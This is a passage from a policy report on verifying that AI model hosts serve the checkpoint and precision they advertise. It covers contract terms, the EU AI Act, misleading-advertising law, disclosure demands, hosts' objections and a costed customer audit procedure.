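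Cerebras' *Change log* describes a version header, a field that customers can add to a request to choose how the endpoint formats log-probabilities. Hosts could offer a similar field for choosing the version of the weights.

### Terms of service

Standard terms mostly protect the host. In its *Terms of Service*, Hugging Face reserves the right to modify, suspend or discontinue any part of its services at any time. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reports in *Together AI Terms of Service* that Together AI provides its platform "as is". It concludes that customers can't claim breach of warranty for errors under these terms, though consumer law in the EU and UK may preserve some rights.

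Larger customers can negotiate their contracts with hosts. DeepInfra's *Terms of Service*, last modified in October 2026, incorporate the service order that each customer signs, so DeepInfra and the customer could specify the checkpoint and precision in that order. A customer who signs up online is less likely to have this option.

Zhou and colleagues propose a definition of honest service that could form the core of such a clause. Its first condition is:

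D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

S(x) is the distribution of the endpoint's complete answers to a request x, including any hidden reasoning, and M\*(x) is the corresponding distribution for the model the customer contracted for. D measures the distance between the two distributions, and ε is the largest distance allowed. The second condition is that the customer's bill equals the published price for the tokens the service used.

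To make this enforceable, the contract would have to name the checkpoint, the reference settings, the distance measure and the value of ε. It should also allow the customer to test, since some hosts' terms restrict benchmarking.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the model poses systemic risk. A company that only hosts another developer's model is not normally its provider.

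A company that modifies a model can become a provider. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The company's new duties cover only the modification.

Quantization falls far below this threshold. If a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and a host quantizes it using one million tokens of sample text, the quantization uses less than a ten-millionth of the original training computation. Quantizing a model therefore doesn't by itself give a host a provider's duties, however much it changes the model's answers.

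Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems, such as systems for hiring or credit decisions, to have a written agreement with their suppliers of components and services. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the company needs to comply with the Act. Once these duties apply, a company that builds a high-risk system on a hosted model has a good reason to ask the host to disclose which checkpoint and precision it uses and to give notice of changes.

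The Act does not give ordinary customers a right to verify the model. Zhou and colleagues compared the Act with six other groups of standards and rules, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, the ISO/IEC 42001 management standard and China's rules for generative AI services. Several of these cover malicious components in the supply chain, but none requires a host to let customers check which model produced a response or whether the token count on the bill is right.

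### Misleading claims about a model

General rules on advertising and sales are probably more useful against substitution. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under the Commission's long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and matters to their decisions. The Commission doesn't have to prove the company intended to deceive.

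These rules would apply most clearly to a host that sells one model under another's name. A host that advertises BF16 and serves FP8 has also made a false statement, but the Commission would have to show that the difference matters to customers.

Undisclosed quantization is harder to judge when the host lists only the model's name. A customer could argue that "GLM 5.2" means the weights its developer released. The host could reply that many companies sell FP4 versions under the same name and that accuracy hardly changes. But the customer may still pay more, because the FP4 endpoints in the collectgarbage audit typically gave answers 6% to 7% longer.

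EU law has separate rules on misleading claims for consumers and businesses. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading statements about a product's main characteristics, but it protects only consumers, and most customers of model endpoints are businesses. A 2006 directive on misleading advertising protects businesses, and each member state enforces it in its own way. The UK also has separate rules, with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 covering consumers and regulations from 2008 covering businesses.

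An "as is" clause may limit what a customer can claim under a contract, but it doesn't prevent a regulator from acting on misleading advertising. Regulators could make such action easier by publishing guidance on what a model name implies. A sensible default would be that the name means the developer's checkpoint at native precision unless the host says otherwise next to the price.

### Five demands, from cheapest to most expensive

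| Demand | Cost to the host | Benefit to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint hash, precision and output limit | Almost nothing | A specific claim to test |
| Version identifier and notice of changes | Some engineering and record-keeping | Knowing when to test again |
| Seeds and log-probabilities | Moderate engineering, and possible conflicts with methods that speed up inference | Much more sensitive tests |
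| Independent sampling audits | Staff time to answer the findings | Evidence that doesn't come from the host |
| Attestation | Special hardware, more engineering and some throughput | Evidence about the code and weights behind each answer |

Hosts already know everything in the first row. A host that makes its own conversion could publish the hash of its file and name the official checkpoint it started from. It should also publish the default reasoning level, sampling settings and system prompt, because settings like these caused many of the faults described in earlier sections. A dishonest host could publish a false hash, but that would be easier to disprove than a vague model name.

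Hosts should include a version identifier in every reply and change it whenever the weights or the serving stack change. The identifier works best in two parts, one for the weights and precision and the other for the software. A researcher can then see whether a new result followed a bug fix or a change of model.

Log-probabilities reveal little about an open model that a competitor couldn't calculate from the published weights. Cerebras returns them and is adding a separate field for the log-probabilities of reasoning tokens. Seeds are harder to support because the host also has to disclose how its software turns a seed into random numbers.

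Artificial Analysis and *Token Arena* already test endpoints independently. *Token Arena* repeats its fidelity comparison every week and doesn't accept payment for a place in its rankings. But its prompts are fixed, so a host could learn to recognize them. To avoid this, an auditor should use ordinary customer accounts and new prompts each time.

MLPerf Endpoints, an industry standard for measuring performance, could also include a test of whether hosts serve the weights they claim. MLCommons, a consortium of more than 125 organizations, announced it in March 2026. Its software can send requests to any endpoint, including a commercial one, and measures time to first token, throughput and response time at different levels of load. Companies submit their own results for peer review and audit, and submissions were due to open on a rolling basis from the second quarter of 2026. The first demonstration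 included results from AMD, Google, Intel, KRAI and NVIDIA for models such as gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1.

These measurements concern speed, which a host can improve by lowering the model's precision. MLCommons could add a comparison with a reference deployment, since its software already connects to endpoints. But a company that submits its own results chooses when and how to run the test, so customers would still need unannounced checks.

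### Hosts' objections

Hosts compete partly on their software, and some may regard their quantization methods as trade secrets. The easiest requests to meet, for a hash and a format name, don't reveal how the host chose its scale factors or wrote its calculation code. An attestation can expose more, because customers may want to inspect the code it identifies. The host could instead let an independent auditor read that code under a confidentiality agreement.

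A rule requiring advance notice would work better if it covered only planned changes to the weights or precision. Hosts could then make urgent repairs immediately and record them in a public log the same day. A rule requiring two weeks' notice of every change would have delayed Microsoft's repair of the reasoning setting on Azure.

Cost is a stronger objection to requiring a particular precision. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of serving Qwen 3.5 397B on B300 chips at $0.46 per million tokens in BF16 and $0.15 in FP4, at the same speed per user. If regulators banned the cheaper version, customers who are satisfied with it would have to pay more, whereas requiring hosts to disclose the precision would let customers choose.

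Hosts also have good reason to fear false accusations. Fireworks AI warns that the weights on Hugging Face can differ from what the developer runs in its own API, so an honest host can fail a comparison with that API. Auditors can reduce this risk by running the published weights themselves, deciding in advance how large a difference to allow, and giving the host time to respond. A host can help by disclosing its settings, because an auditor who has to guess them is more likely to make a mistake.

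### Ordinary and high-risk uses

Every customer can reasonably expect hosts to meet the first two demands. A company that uses a model to sort support tickets can then choose a host, test it on a few hundred tickets and repeat the test after each change. It probably doesn't need seeds or attestation, since staff will notice if the sorting gets much worse.

Hospitals, banks that make credit decisions and researchers who publish safety results need stronger assurance than most customers, because a mistake may do serious harm before anyone notices it, and someone may ask months later which model gave a particular answer. These customers should ask for a dedicated endpoint with a fixed checkpoint, a contractual right to audit and a record of the model version that produced each reply. If they need evidence that the claimed weights produced every answer, they should choose a host that offers attestation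 or run the weights on hardware they control.

Regulators could focus on what individual customers can't easily obtain themselves. They could require hosts to disclose the checkpoint and precision next to the price, and bar them from banning good-faith tests in their standard terms. They could also buy access anonymously and test it. Requiring attestation for every endpoint would be premature, because support on AI chips is uneven and an attestation doesn't show whether the prompt template or parser works correctly.

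### An audit that a customer can run

A customer can run a useful audit without special help from the host. The costs below assume that a rented chip costs $5 an hour, about twice the $2.26 that SemiAnalysis' BF16 figures imply for a B300 (1,366 tokens per second at $0.46 per million tokens). The lower endpoint costs use Together AI's prices for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, which are $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. The higher endpoint costs assume prices five times as high.

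| Step | Requests to the endpoint | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check settings, limits and tool calls | 160 | Under $2 |
| Run the official weights for six hours | None | $30 on one chip, $240 on eight |
| Recompute answers at temperature zero | 200 | Under 10 cents |
| Compare answers at temperature 1 | 250 | Under 10 cents |
| Compare accuracy on the customer's own task | 620 | $2 to $10 |
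| Repeat the temperature 1 test weekly for a year | 13,000 | Under $5 |

The first step is to send every request to the same host. On OpenRouter, the customer does this by naming the host in the `only` field and setting `allow_fallbacks` to false. Setting `require_parameters` to true also excludes endpoints that don't support every setting in the request. The customer should save each complete reply, with the time and the name of the host that answered.

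The customer can then look for common faults. Sending 20 prompts at each of three reasoning levels shows whether answer length changes with the setting. A request for a very long answer tests the output limit, and about 100 tool calls will reveal most serious parser faults. If a check fails, the customer can report the problem to the host before paying for a reference deployment.

To set up the reference, the customer downloads the official checkpoint, compares its hash with the published one and runs the model according to the developer's instructions. The weights of gpt-oss-120b fit on one 80-gigabyte chip. Qwen 3.5 397B needs about 800 gigabytes at 16 bits, and Kimi K3 needs even more at 4 bits, so each requires a server with several large chips. The customer spends most of the rental time loading the model and correcting the setup. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured, eight B300 chips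 could generate all the Qwen answers for the accuracy test in less than ten minutes.

The customer should set the margins before testing the host. For accuracy, the margin is the largest acceptable loss on the task, such as 5 points. For the output distribution, the margin should come from several honest deployments of the official weights. A few are enough for a first screening, but a public accusation would need many more. Fireworks AI's *How Fireworks evaluates quantization precisely and interpretably* recommends divergence over benchmark scores for detecting quantization effects, because the scores are too noisy. Customers benefit from both measures, since a small divergence may not affect their work.

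The three tests detect different problems. The first collects 200 answers of 100 tokens each at temperature zero and checks all 20,000 tokens against the reference, which is usually enough to reveal 4-bit weights and often enough to reveal smaller changes. For a reasoning model, the endpoint must also return the full reasoning text. The second test collects ten short answers to each of 25 prompts at temperature 1, in case the host treats requests at temperature zero differently. Neither of these two tests is reliable if the host substitutes another model for only a small share of requests.

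The accuracy test needs the most tokens. If the reference solves 90% of the tasks and the endpoint is equally good, the customer needs about 620 answers from each to have a 90% chance of confirming that the endpoint's accuracy is less than 5 points lower. Confirming that it is less than 2 points lower would take about 3,850 answers from each. The cost in the table assumes 2,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens per task.

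After the first audit, the customer can stop renting the server and reuse the saved reference answers. A weekly test is cheap, but at the 5% level an endpoint serving the claimed weights would still fail two or three times a year. The customer should therefore repeat a failed test with new requests before acting on it. The full audit is also worth repeating when the host announces a change of weights.

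If the mismatch persists, the customer should send the host the prompts, replies, times and settings, and ask about the template, reasoning level, engine version and precision. Two weeks is a reasonable time to wait for an answer, unless the fault is causing harm. The host may find a bug, disclose a quantized version or point out a mistake in the audit. In each case, the customer should rerun the tests.

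If the host doesn't explain the result, the customer can change hosts and publish the data, including the measured difference between the endpoint and the official weights. Accusing the host of substitution requires more evidence, such as a fingerprint that repeatedly matches another model, an admission, or internal company records.
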